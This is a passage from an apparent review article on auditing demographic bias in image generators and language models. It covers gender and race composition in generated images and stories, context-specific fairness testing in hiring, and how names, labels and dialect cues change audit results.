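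The entropy figures show that the gender split varied between prompts. A split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27 for the GPT-4o generator, presumably because it averaged over prompts. The model must have drawn almost all men for many prompts and almost all women for some others, which is consistent with the 54% of prompts that gave 20 people of the same gender.

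Google used a similar count in *Imagen 3* (2024). The share of prompts for which every image showed the same perceived gender fell from 50% for Imagen 2 to 15.5% for Imagen 3. OpenAI's more recent *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) contain no figures on who appears.

Mucher and colleagues' November 2026 audit is among the most detailed audits of recent models, although it tested fast, cheap versions: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs. The average distance from the US census was 0.31 for both Flux and Imagen and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion, all far above the roughly 0.06 that chance would produce. These averages don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers picked jobs, places and surnames that were common in each racial group.

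All three models drew too few Black people by this standard. Imagen was the most extreme, with only 172 Black faces in about 15,000 images. It fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%, and "A person from Baltimore" produced far too many white people. Surnames strongly linked to one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1 for every model. The models seem to respond to an obvious cue and otherwise fall back on a default.

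### Talking animals

Composition audits of text need a different kind of label, because nobody can see the characters. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) of the University of Washington studied stories about talking animals, which have no obvious sex. They asked six language models to continue a line in which an animal says, "I must go to the river." They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the destination (river, farm, kitchen or store), and ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures, which produced 23,800 stories.

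A program identified which pronouns referred to the animal, and its results closely matched the researchers' reading of 200 stories. The researchers took the reference distribution from an earlier survey in which 1,327 people had continued almost the same line. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
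|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Female animals appeared in 513 stories, or 2.2%. Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write one. But the survey covered only the river, and the share in the models' river stories was 2.8%, so comparing river stories alone puts the figure closer to five times. The survey's respondents were readers of a data journalism site and may also not be typical, but neither limitation comes close to explaining the gap.

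Walsh suspects that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias and have almost erased female animals as a result, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). The evidence in the table is mixed. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, but when it gave animals a gender, its balance of males and females was close to people's. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were the least neutral and had two of the worst balances. Mistral fits the explanation better because its animals were mostly neutral and only nine in 4,200 stories were female, all cats.

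The choice of categories also affects the ranking. With three categories, OLMo 3 is the furthest from people, at a total variation distance of 0.39, because its animals so often have no gender. Counting only the animals with a gender makes OLMo 3 the closest. Stories with heroines are still rare in all six models.

### Stories about people in ten languages

*StereoTales* fixes one attribute of the main character in each prompt, such as a low income, and leaves the other 18 dimensions of the character's profile open. The researchers combined 79 attribute values with 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, and had native speakers translate them into ten languages. Each of 23 models wrote one story per prompt, about 650,000 in all. Three language models then read each story and filled in the character's profile.

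The researchers avoided the dispute over the reference by comparing each model with itself. Their measure is

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b),

where a is the attribute in the prompt and b is one that the model added. If 10% of all characters work in the arts but 40% of non-binary characters do, the lift is 4. The researchers kept an association if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

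Le Jeune and Rivera Campos (2026), in *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation*, found 1,580 associations in the output of 23 models. Many were harmless, such as older people being retired, but human raters considered 118 of them harmful. Every model produced between 20 and 45 of these. All 23 linked non-binary people with the arts, 12 linked Jewish people with finance, and three linked women with administrative jobs. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages, so an audit only in English would miss many of them. The raters were all in the UK and mostly white, so they probably overlooked some stereotypes that are familiar elsewhere.

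Comparing a model with itself can miss attributes that are common across its outputs. An attribute that more than half of all characters share can never reach a lift of 2, because P(b | a) can't exceed 1. If a model made 90% of its characters men whatever the prompt, this method would show no association with men, but a simple count would show the imbalance, so the two methods work best together.

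### How people look and how much they differ

A generator could match any reference perfectly and still portray one group worse than another. In a study that Finkley and colleagues cite, Lucy and Bamman found that stories by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power. Equalizing the numbers of heroes and heroines would not remove this difference in how they are portrayed.

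*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable difference in images. The researchers generated 51,300 faces with 27 models, using prompts that named a racial, ethnic or national group but never mentioned looks. Three automated attractiveness scorers did not all rank the same group first, but all three ranked the faces from Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian prompts last. Because the scorers may be biased, the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. On one scorer, white faces scored higher than Black faces by 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated images, so bias in the scorer can't easily account for the whole gap.

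Shares also don't show whether the members of a group all look alike, since ten Black doctors with nearly the same face still count as ten. Mucher and colleagues measured this with a "homogeneity gap", the average similarity of two images from the same group minus the average similarity of two images from different groups. They computed similarity from embeddings, which distributional tests of text also use. Some gap is normal because members of a racial group share physical features, but a larger gap for one group suggests that the model depicts that group with less variety.

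In all three models, Black faces resembled each other more than faces in other groups did. In Imagen's images, the average similarity was 0.405 among faces with the darkest skin and 0.183 among those with medium skin. Imagen produced only 40 images in the darkest range, so 0.405 is a rough estimate. An auditor would probably have to name the group in the prompt, as Alvero and colleagues did, to get enough images for a better estimate.

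## The case for testing in the setting where the model is used

When GPT-5.1 gave the animals in its stories a gender, only 3% were female. A parent choosing a storytelling app could use that figure, but a bank that wants the same model to sort loan applications could use it only if someone had shown that models that write few female animals also turn down more women.

Supporters of testing in the setting of use think a bias score is meaningful only if it predicts what happens to people in a particular use. They want auditors to pick the use first, such as screening résumés for a hospital, and then test the model with the prompts, software and decisions involved in that use.

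### The argument against a generally fair model

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) makes the theoretical case for testing a model in the setting where it is used. Researchers already knew that a system usually can't satisfy several common fairness measures at once. The paper argues that a general-purpose language model can't satisfy even one demanding measure across all its uses, and that the main ways of making a narrower system fair each fail for such a model.

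The simplest way to try to prevent bias is to hide people's group membership from the system. A lender can delete the gender column from a table of loan data, but language models learn from ordinary text, where such information appears throughout. Removing it can also remove meaning. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, the reader can no longer work out that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from posts that never state them.

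Designers of search engines also try to be fair to the people whose content appears in the results, usually by dividing exposure among them. A chatbot can do this when a user asks for coffee shops in San Francisco. If the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot may answer with information from several websites without sending anyone to them, so there is no exposure to divide.

A model can pass a bias test in one setting and fail it in another. Suppose a model accepts 80% of applicants with a degree and 40% of those without one, whatever their group. In one city, half of group A and half of group B have degrees, so both groups have a selection rate of 60% and the model passes the four-fifths rule. In another city, 75% of group A and 25% of group B have degrees, so the selection rates are 70% and 50%. The impact ratio there is 0.71, and the model fails the rule. Anthis and colleagues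 cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on. A court can adjust a narrow risk-scoring tool to its own district, but a language model has no single target population.

The traits that a model should ignore also change with the task. A lender may want it to ignore gender, while a doctor may need it to consider sex or pregnancy. Someone writing an email about a conflict at work may need it to account for the gender dynamics. A model trained to ignore every sensitive trait in every task would have too little information to be useful.

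Finally, companies often feed one model's output into another, and the combined system can be unfair even if each model is fair on its own. Anthis and colleagues credit this point to Dwork and Ilvento. Suppose one model summarizes résumés and a second, which ignores names, uses the summaries to select applicants for interviews. The summaries are equally accurate for men and women, but 60% of the men's summaries mention leadership and only 40% of the women's do. The second model selects half of the applicants whose summaries mention leadership and a quarter of the others. Each model could pass its own audit, but together they select 40% of the men and 35% of the women.

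### A guarantee and a prediction

Despite its title, the paper doesn't prove that a fair language model is impossible. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that a new definition of fairness might avoid the problems they describe.

The argument for testing a model in the setting where it is used gives good reason to think that a model can pass an audit in one setting and fail in another. But even if an audit guarantees nothing about other settings, its result is still informative about them if models that do well in one use usually do well in others. Only experiments can settle whether they do.

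The strength of the argument also depends on the audit method. In the two-city example, the model's selections depend only on applicants' degrees, so changing an applicant's group in the prompt would make no difference in either city. An audit with counterfactual prompts would therefore give the same result in both, although the selection rates differ. Anthis and colleagues object that changing a few words is far from an adequate test of counterfactual fairness.

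Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can also adapt to its task. For example, a bank can instruct it to ignore gender, while a hospital can leave that instruction out. Anthis and colleagues accept that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in whatever way the context requires, but they warn that a model relied on to ensure fairness could reinforce its own blind spots.

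### Defining unfairness before measuring it

After choosing a use, an auditor still has to define what would count as unfair in it. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, divide measurement into four steps. The auditor states what to measure and for whom, defines it precisely, turns the definition into a scoring procedure, and applies the procedure to data. Truong and colleagues argue that researchers often skip the precise definition and go straight from a broad idea such as "stereotyping" to a score.

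Their own definition comes from work in political philosophy on equality of opportunity. A system h is fair if

F^h(b | s, d) = F^h(b | s′, d)

for every d and every pair s and s′. Here b is the benefit or harm that a person receives, and F^h is its probability distribution. The letter s stands for "morally arbitrary" factors, which should make no difference in this setting, and d stands for "morally decisive" factors, which can justify a difference. People who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same chances, whatever their group.

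Several measures used in other kinds of audit are special cases of this definition. If b is an interview and nothing justifies a difference, the definition requires equal selection rates. If d is whether the applicant is qualified, it requires equalized odds. Counterfactual prompts hold d constant by giving every group the same résumé.

The auditor has to decide what belongs under b, s and d in the formula, and Truong and colleagues think the auditor must base this decision on the setting. They criticize the test that compared the tone of texts about a baker and an accountant, because it treats occupation as if it should not affect tone. Jobs differ in pay, hours and working conditions, so a difference in tone may be accurate.

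They compare that test with two others that are also said to detect stereotypes. One counts the words that set a marginalized group apart from a dominant one, and the other averages emotional ratings of the words in a text. The three scores have different scales, and nobody knows how to convert one into another. None has a threshold for an unacceptable score, which would also depend on how the model is used. Truong and colleagues suggest that offensive output 1% of the time might be acceptable in a general assistant but not in a mental health service.

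The framework can make an auditor write down their assumptions about which factors are arbitrary, so that other people can dispute them, but it isn't meant to resolve those disagreements. For example, a paid subscription looks like a legitimate reason for better service, but it can exclude poorer users.

### Do short tests predict longer tasks?

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a standard measure of gender bias predicts bias in more realistic tasks. The standard test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probability that the next word is male ("he", "boy") with the probability that it is female. The researchers used 40 occupations, 20 with mostly male workers and 20 with mostly female workers.

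For comparison, they had models write three kinds of longer text about the same occupations:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job
- a "persona", the short profile of an imaginary customer that product designers use, for someone in the job
- a simple paragraph about a person with the job, for people learning English.

Each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation for each task. The researchers counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female. They dropped texts that had no gendered pronouns.

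They then calculated three scores for every task:

neutrality = (1/O) Σ |p_m − p_f|

skew = (1/O) Σ (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = (1/O) Σ (p_s − p_a)

The sums run over the O occupations. For each one, p_m and p_f are the male and female shares of the texts or, in the short test, the matching word probabilities. The share that fits the occupation's majority gender is p_s, and the share that goes against it is p_a. The table shows how the scores differ for three invented models that write about nurses and engineers.

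| Invented model | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of nurses are women, 90% of engineers are men | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Everyone is a man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of each occupation are women | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lum and colleagues tested nine models, all now outdated, including three sizes of Meta's Llama-2, four of Google's Flan-PaLM, and GPT-4. Word probabilities were unavailable for two, so the comparison with the short test covered only seven. They ranked the models on each test and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated.

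| Correlation with the short test | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The short test was also no help in choosing a model. Of the three sizes of Llama-2, the middle one scored as the least biased on the short test, but it was best on only three of the nine realistic measures, as many as a random choice would get on average. Among all seven models, the one that scored best on the short test was never the best on the matching realistic measure, though a random choice would do that badly about a quarter of the time.

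Seven models are too few to show that the tests are unrelated. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues also used an odd ranking rule that treated the lowest score as the least biased even when it was negative. A model that made every character a woman would have a skew of −1 and count as the best. They conclude only that there is no evidence yet that the short test is a reliable substitute for the longer ones, and that conclusion holds up.

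Results on one realistic task did not predict results on another either. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English lessons, and 0.18 between personas and English lessons. Sampling variation is probably not the main reason, because each skew score is based on up to 1,200 texts or more, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.06. This is the study's best evidence for testing each use separately. It also suggests that a more realistic benchmark may not be able to replace the old ones, since a school that wants English exercises would learn little about bias in those exercises from a model's bedtime stories.

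The tasks were also only partly realistic. Real parents word their requests in many ways, and nobody measured whether the stories affected what children believed about jobs. Lum and colleagues say a teacher should not rely on their exercise alone to choose a model. They did try ten wordings of each task on the Llama-2 models, and the scores varied more between wordings of the short test than between wordings of any of the longer tasks.

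### Summaries for a simulated manager

Lum and colleagues examined only the generated text, while Zollo and colleagues also examined a decision based on it. In the latter experiment, a company wants a language model to summarize each application for a social work job in two or three sentences, which a hiring manager will read before choosing whom to interview.

GPT-4o wrote 250 résumés without names. The researchers made four copies of each, identical except for the name, which was typically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Five small open models summarized all 1,000. The researchers measured the quality of the summaries with ROUGE, which scores how much of the wording of a reference summary reappears in the new one. A much larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the reference summaries.

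Llama-2-7B had the highest average score, and every model's scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other. A company that looked only at these figures might choose Llama-2-7B and claim that no fairer model was available.

Llama-3-70B then simulated the manager. It rated each applicant from 1 to 10 based on the summary, and applicants rated 9 or 10 got interviews. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, white applicants got interviews about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic applicants did. With summaries from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was less than two percentage points.

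In one example, Alibaba's Qwen-2 summarized the same résumé in 1,009 characters for John Harris and 733 for Diego Hernandez. It described John as "dedicated and compassionate" and Diego as "dedicated". Diego's summary had the better ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33, but only John got an interview in the simulation. When Zollo and colleagues compared the models on the length and tone of their summaries and on words that suggest reliability or emotional intelligence, Gemma-2-2B treated the groups more equally than Llama-2-7B did. An auditor who knew what social work managers look for could have found the problem without simulating any decisions.

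The manager might have been reacting to the names instead of the summaries. To check, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarize the résumés without names and then added the names. The interview rates ranged from 36.4% to 38.4%, a gap of 2 points instead of 5.2. They concluded that most of the discrimination came from the summaries.

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion firmly. Each group had 250 applicants, so 5.2 points is 13 interviews and 2 points is five. If an unbiased system made independent decisions about four groups of 250 and interviewed 37% of applicants on average, the gap between the highest and lowest group interview rates would be about six points. Here the groups had the same résumés, so their rates should be closer. How much closer depends on the same-prompt baseline, which the researchers did not report.

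A simulated manager can still show that decisions can be unequal even when quality scores are equal. It also lets an auditor change the summaries while keeping the decision-maker the same, and it is cheap enough to run thousands of times. But it can't show how a human manager would react. A person might not favor long, warm summaries as a language model does, and might open the résumé itself. The cutoff of 9 is also arbitrary, and a cutoff of 7 could give a larger gap, a smaller one or none. Zollo and colleagues present the experiment as a plausible scenario, not an accurate simulation of hiring. To estimate the effect in a real company, an auditor would have to give the summaries to its managers.

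### Writing and screening 35,280 résumés

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, tested two stages of hiring on a much larger scale. Job seekers now use language models to write their applications, and employers use them to screen the applications they receive. Researchers at Bocconi University in Italy had registered the study plan in May 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*.

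Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The researchers randomly told the models that the applicant was a man or a woman, then had models score the résumés and suggest salaries. This let them separate bias in writing from bias in screening.

The writing differed by gender. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81% of the time, similar to the result for AI-written German résumés.

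In the screening, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, gives the figures in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). The gap was about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female applicant's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. The gap in suggested pay averaged 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, far less than the real gender pay gap.

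Telling the models to be neutral made little difference. Telling them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than was needed to close gaps of 2 or 3%. These results make it less likely that a company can make a general-purpose model fair for its own use by adding a sentence to the prompt. Bot Mutiny reports that adding details about the applicant's education and experience worked somewhat better, since it reduced some of the differences in the writing.

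Carrasco Farré concludes that auditors should test one occupation at a time, since an average across occupations can hide these gaps, as pooling did in the pymetrics data. He also thinks earlier studies of AI hiring contradicted each other because the gaps run in opposite directions in different occupations.

The study is good evidence against a single score for "hiring", but the share of women in an occupation did predict the direction of the gap, and other researchers have found the same pattern. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several medium-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements and asked whether to call back a man or an equally qualified woman. Most models tended to favor men, especially for better-paid jobs, but women had lower callback rates in male-dominated occupations and higher ones in occupations associated with women. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) changed only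 the name and gender on more than 14,000 invented Mexican résumés. Résumés for truck-driving jobs scored higher when the applicant was changed from a woman to a man, and those for nursing or primary school teaching jobs scored higher when the applicant was changed from a man to a woman.

A finding about hiring held for other models and in another country, but in Lum and colleagues' experiment a finding about sentence completion did not hold for stories. These results are compatible because the hiring studies varied the details of one use, judging applicants, whereas Lum and colleagues compared different uses. Lum and colleagues also examined which model was least biased, while the hiring studies examined where bias appears. An auditor may therefore be able to predict which jobs carry a risk of bias without knowing which model is least biased.

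The PNAS experiment has the same limitation as the simulated manager. It used invented applicants, English text and the US labor market, and it did not follow anyone through a real application. The pattern also depended on the model and on whether a name or an explicit statement indicated the applicant's gender.

### Testing the whole system

Two other investigations found problems that an audit of a model alone would probably miss, although neither compared demographic groups. *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) used real résumés and job postings from before ChatGPT. Three open models rewrote the résumés to fit the postings, and the study used an automated score of how closely each résumé matched its posting in place of the employer's software. In pools of 20 applicants, a single rewrite replaced more than half of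 the top five.

Much of the new content was invented. A check of every rewritten sentence flagged 37% to 74% as unsupported by the original. Removing or replacing this material canceled nearly all the apparent improvement in the match, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. An audit that tested the screening software only on untouched résumés would have missed this reshuffling. If some groups use AI to write applications more than others, the reshuffling could also create gaps between groups, though Pappalardo's experiment didn't test for that.

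The campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms and reported in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) that the same algorithm gave identical résumés different scores on different attempts. Generic AI-written résumés also scored higher than human-written ones, even though they left out obvious information. The developer of the underlying model could not have found either problem by testing the model without the platform's prompts and scoring rules.

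### The cost of testing every use

Supporters of the other approaches reply that doing this for every use is impractical. Anthis and colleagues largely concede this, since developing a fairness measure for just one context takes a lot of work, and the combinations of populations, uses and traits multiply too quickly for any realistic effort to cover them.

Even the PNAS study was small by this standard, with 360 résumés per occupation, or about 180 for each gender. If a model screened each résumé once, the margin of error for one occupation's gap in pass rates could be about ten percentage points, twice the 4.8-point gap the study found for a whole group of occupations. Auditing one occupation at a time, as Carrasco Farré recommends, would take many more résumés. Covering eight combinations of race and gender in ten countries at the same precision would take about 1.4 million.

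Generating the text is easier, though, than finding out what harms people in each setting and agreeing on what would justify a difference, which take interviews and experts. Truong and colleagues accept that auditors have to choose, and suggest giving priority to harms that are common, severe or concentrated in particular groups. Anthis and colleagues want developers to share information about how people use their models, and suggest that AI systems could help write and score the tests. OpenAI got realistic requests on a large scale by replaying real chats under different names, but outside auditors don't have the chat logs this requires.

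Tests designed for one use are also hard to compare. A city choosing between two chatbots for its housing office would learn little from a study of one chatbot's medical advice and a study of the other's cover letters. A standard set of counterfactual prompts would at least test both models the same way. Lum and colleagues' correlations are a reason to distrust the resulting ranking, but the city still has to choose, and a test built for its own housing office might take months.

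The legal objection is that a realistic test is hard to specify in advance. New York's hiring law can require an impact ratio because anyone can calculate one from a list of decisions. In 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI under conditions that "mirror as closely as possible" its real use. Zollo and colleagues point out that such rules don't specify the measure, the procedure or the conditions to test. A company can comply with a test that reveals very little, and can choose, deliberately or not, the version that makes its system look fair. Realistic conditions are also hard to reproduce, and another of their experiments shows that results from single questions may not hold in longer conversations.

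The objection is weaker where the model's use leads to a decision. US discrimination law has separate statutes for employment, credit and housing, and the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Regulators in these areas could require a company to test its whole hiring process, including any summaries, and to report the final selection rates. They have no equivalent number to request for chatbots that give advice or tell stories. Zollo and colleagues argue that researchers need to develop reliable tests before lawmakers can usefully require them.

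## Does a name, dialect or label stand for a group?

When auditors compare a model's answers to John and Mary, they usually want to learn how it treats men and women in general. This requires them to assume that any cue for a group, whether a name, a dialect or an explicit label, triggers the same response, and that a fair model would give both groups the same answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

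### One question, four cues

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test whether such cues are interchangeable. The prompts asked for advice about health, salaries or the law in the United States, and each allowed only a yes, a no or a number. In one, the user reported two days of unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender, and put them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B.

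They signaled the user's race and gender in four ways:

- a first name in a memory note, such as "User name is Tyrone", drawn from three separate lists of 200 names
- an explicit label in the same kind of note, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, so that "I have had" became "I done had".

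For each question, the researchers took the average answer with a cue and subtracted the average answer without one:

shift(c, i) = ȳ(c, i) − ȳ(0, i),

where i is the question, c is the cue and 0 means no cue. Suppose Black names make "see a doctor" ten percentage points more likely for weight loss and five points less likely for tremors. If cues are interchangeable, the label "Black" should shift those two answers in much the same way. The correlation between two cues' shifts is 1 if they move the same questions in the same proportions, and about 0 if their effects are unrelated.

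| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same group | 0.99 |
| Two sets of conversations for the same group | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels for the same group | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues for the same group | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues for the same group | 0.49 |
| Black and white prompts with the same type of cue | 0.98 |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity affects a model more than which group it signals.

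The highest correlations, 0.99 and 0.98, are weak evidence that the cues have consistent effects. The researchers subtracted the same no-cue answers from the answers for every cue, and they had only three no-cue answers per question, or one for GPT-5.2. When chance makes the no-cue average too low, every cue seems to raise it. Even if no cue had any effect, this shared noise would produce a correlation of about 0.99 between two lists of 100 Black names. It would produce only about 0.7 between names and dialect, because each question had only one AAVE version to average over. The lower correlations are more informative because they fall below what noise alone would give, so the cues do differ.

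Comparing average outcomes between groups largely avoids this problem, and auditors would report that comparison anyway. Across three tasks and three models, eight of the nine combinations had one cue that pointed to better outcomes for Black users and another that pointed to better outcomes for white users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The gender gap also reversed between cues in eight of the nine. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio of Black to white users' favorable answers ranged from 0.96 to 1.02, depending on the cue. Most gaps were this size or smaller. With so many prompts, even a difference of less than 1% can be statistically significant, so some of the reversals matter little in practice.

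An auditor who used a single cue would have reached a different verdict from the majority of all the cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Verdicts based on names rarely differed from the majority, but in most comparisons three of the seven or eight cues were lists of names, which counted toward that majority. Verdicts based on dialect differed from it in six of the nine combinations.

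A finding of bias or of no bias covers only the cues that the auditor tried. The 2026 audit of pain treatment used names and labels, so it can't rule out that the same models respond differently to a patient who describes the pain in AAVE. Similarly, if a model gives worse advice in response to AAVE, it harms people who write that way, but a test that uses labels or names might show no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction.

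### Why the cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that some cues barely signal the group. They asked the models to guess whether the user behind each prompt was Black, white or of unknown race. The table shows how often the models guessed "Black" when given a Black cue.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99% | 99% | 65% |
| Names, depending on the list | 9–36% | 5–11% | 0% |
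| Dialect | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 1% | under 2% | 0% |

An audit based on names can find equal treatment because the model didn't connect the names with race. The model's guesses about users' race also predicted some answers better than the cues did. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,240 higher to users it took to be Black than to users it took to be white, while the race the cue was meant to signal made a difference of only about $240. However, the guess a model gives when asked may not match what it uses when it gives advice.

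The other explanation is that cues convey more than group membership. Adding an earlier conversation made the prompt several times longer and raised its reading level by about five school grades, while using AAVE lowered the reading level by about two-thirds of a grade. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2 never predicted "Black" from AAVE, yet it recommended salaries 8% lower when the question was in AAVE, so it may have responded to the wording alone. Still, race and reading level together explained less than 5% of the variation in Llama-3.1's answers, and most of the difference between the cues remains unexplained.

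Labels may also lead to more stereotyped output than names do. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had models describe themselves as members of different groups. The descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of "a Hispanic woman".

### What names carry besides race

A name can suggest a person's age, religion, national origin and social class as well as race. Researchers who send invented résumés to employers have long known that the effects of class can be mistaken for effects of race. Suppose a model recommends lower salaries for people whose names suggest they come from poor families, and the Black names in an audit are more common in poor families than the white names. The audit will then show a racial gap even if race itself has no effect.

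Choosing the most distinctive names for a racial group can make them more likely to suggest something besides race. One of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used includes Boruch, Yitzchok and Vasilios as white men's names and Mamadou and Ibrahima as Black men's names, all of which point to particular religious or immigrant communities. Another list includes Bessie, Mable and Minnie as Black women's names, which suggest someone born generations ago.

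To separate the effects of race and class, an auditor can compare Black and white names with similar class associations, or vary class within each race. The distinction may not matter to an applicant named Lakisha, who loses the same money whether the model reacted to her race or to her parents' presumed income. But it does matter for predicting what happens to a Black applicant named Emily.

Names can't signal every group. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) wanted names that would signal non-binary users but could find only names that men and women share, so they relabeled that group "unisex".

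### Dialect as a hidden cue

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues drew attention to dialect with an experiment based on a method from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. They gave models sentences of the form "A person who says [tweet] is", with the tweet in either African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Standard American English, and compared the traits that the models associated with each.

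*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models linked African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty". When the prompt mentioned race explicitly, the same models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. An audit that used only racial labels would therefore have missed the bias against AAVE.

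Kondapally and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent and had the models rate each tweet on 12 traits, including intelligence and rudeness. The AAVE tweets still got worse ratings. Contrary to the 2024 result, naming the dialect made the bias stronger. The two findings may be compatible, because Kondapally and colleagues labeled each tweet's dialect, not its writer's race. A model could learn to describe Black people favorably and still rate text in the dialect poorly.

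The pairs are not perfectly matched. The AAVE tweets are originals, while paid workers wrote the standard versions, which may be more careful for reasons unrelated to dialect. But the pattern also appears in German. Kondapally and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues in which models judged several dialects more negatively than the standard language.

Training may contribute to the problem. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models generally give higher scores to replies in mainstream white English, even when the user writes in African American Language.

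These experiments show how models judge a speaker, but not necessarily how they advise one. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, OLMo2 was more likely to tell users who wrote in AAVE to see a doctor.

### "Maybe we could write an email together?"

Groups can also differ in style within the same dialect. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) tested phrasing that linguists associate with women: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" instead of "I".

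Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for workplace emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with features associated with women and once without them. Four older models, including GPT-4, generally answered the women-associated versions in plainer and less formal language. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications.

In another test, the researchers told the model to sign the document with a man's or a woman's name, and the choice of name had virtually no effect. An audit that used only those names would have found no bias. The placement of the name could be part of the reason, since it appeared in an instruction about the document and not as a stored fact about the user. In OpenAI's study of user names, the rate of stereotypes also depended on where ChatGPT stored the name.

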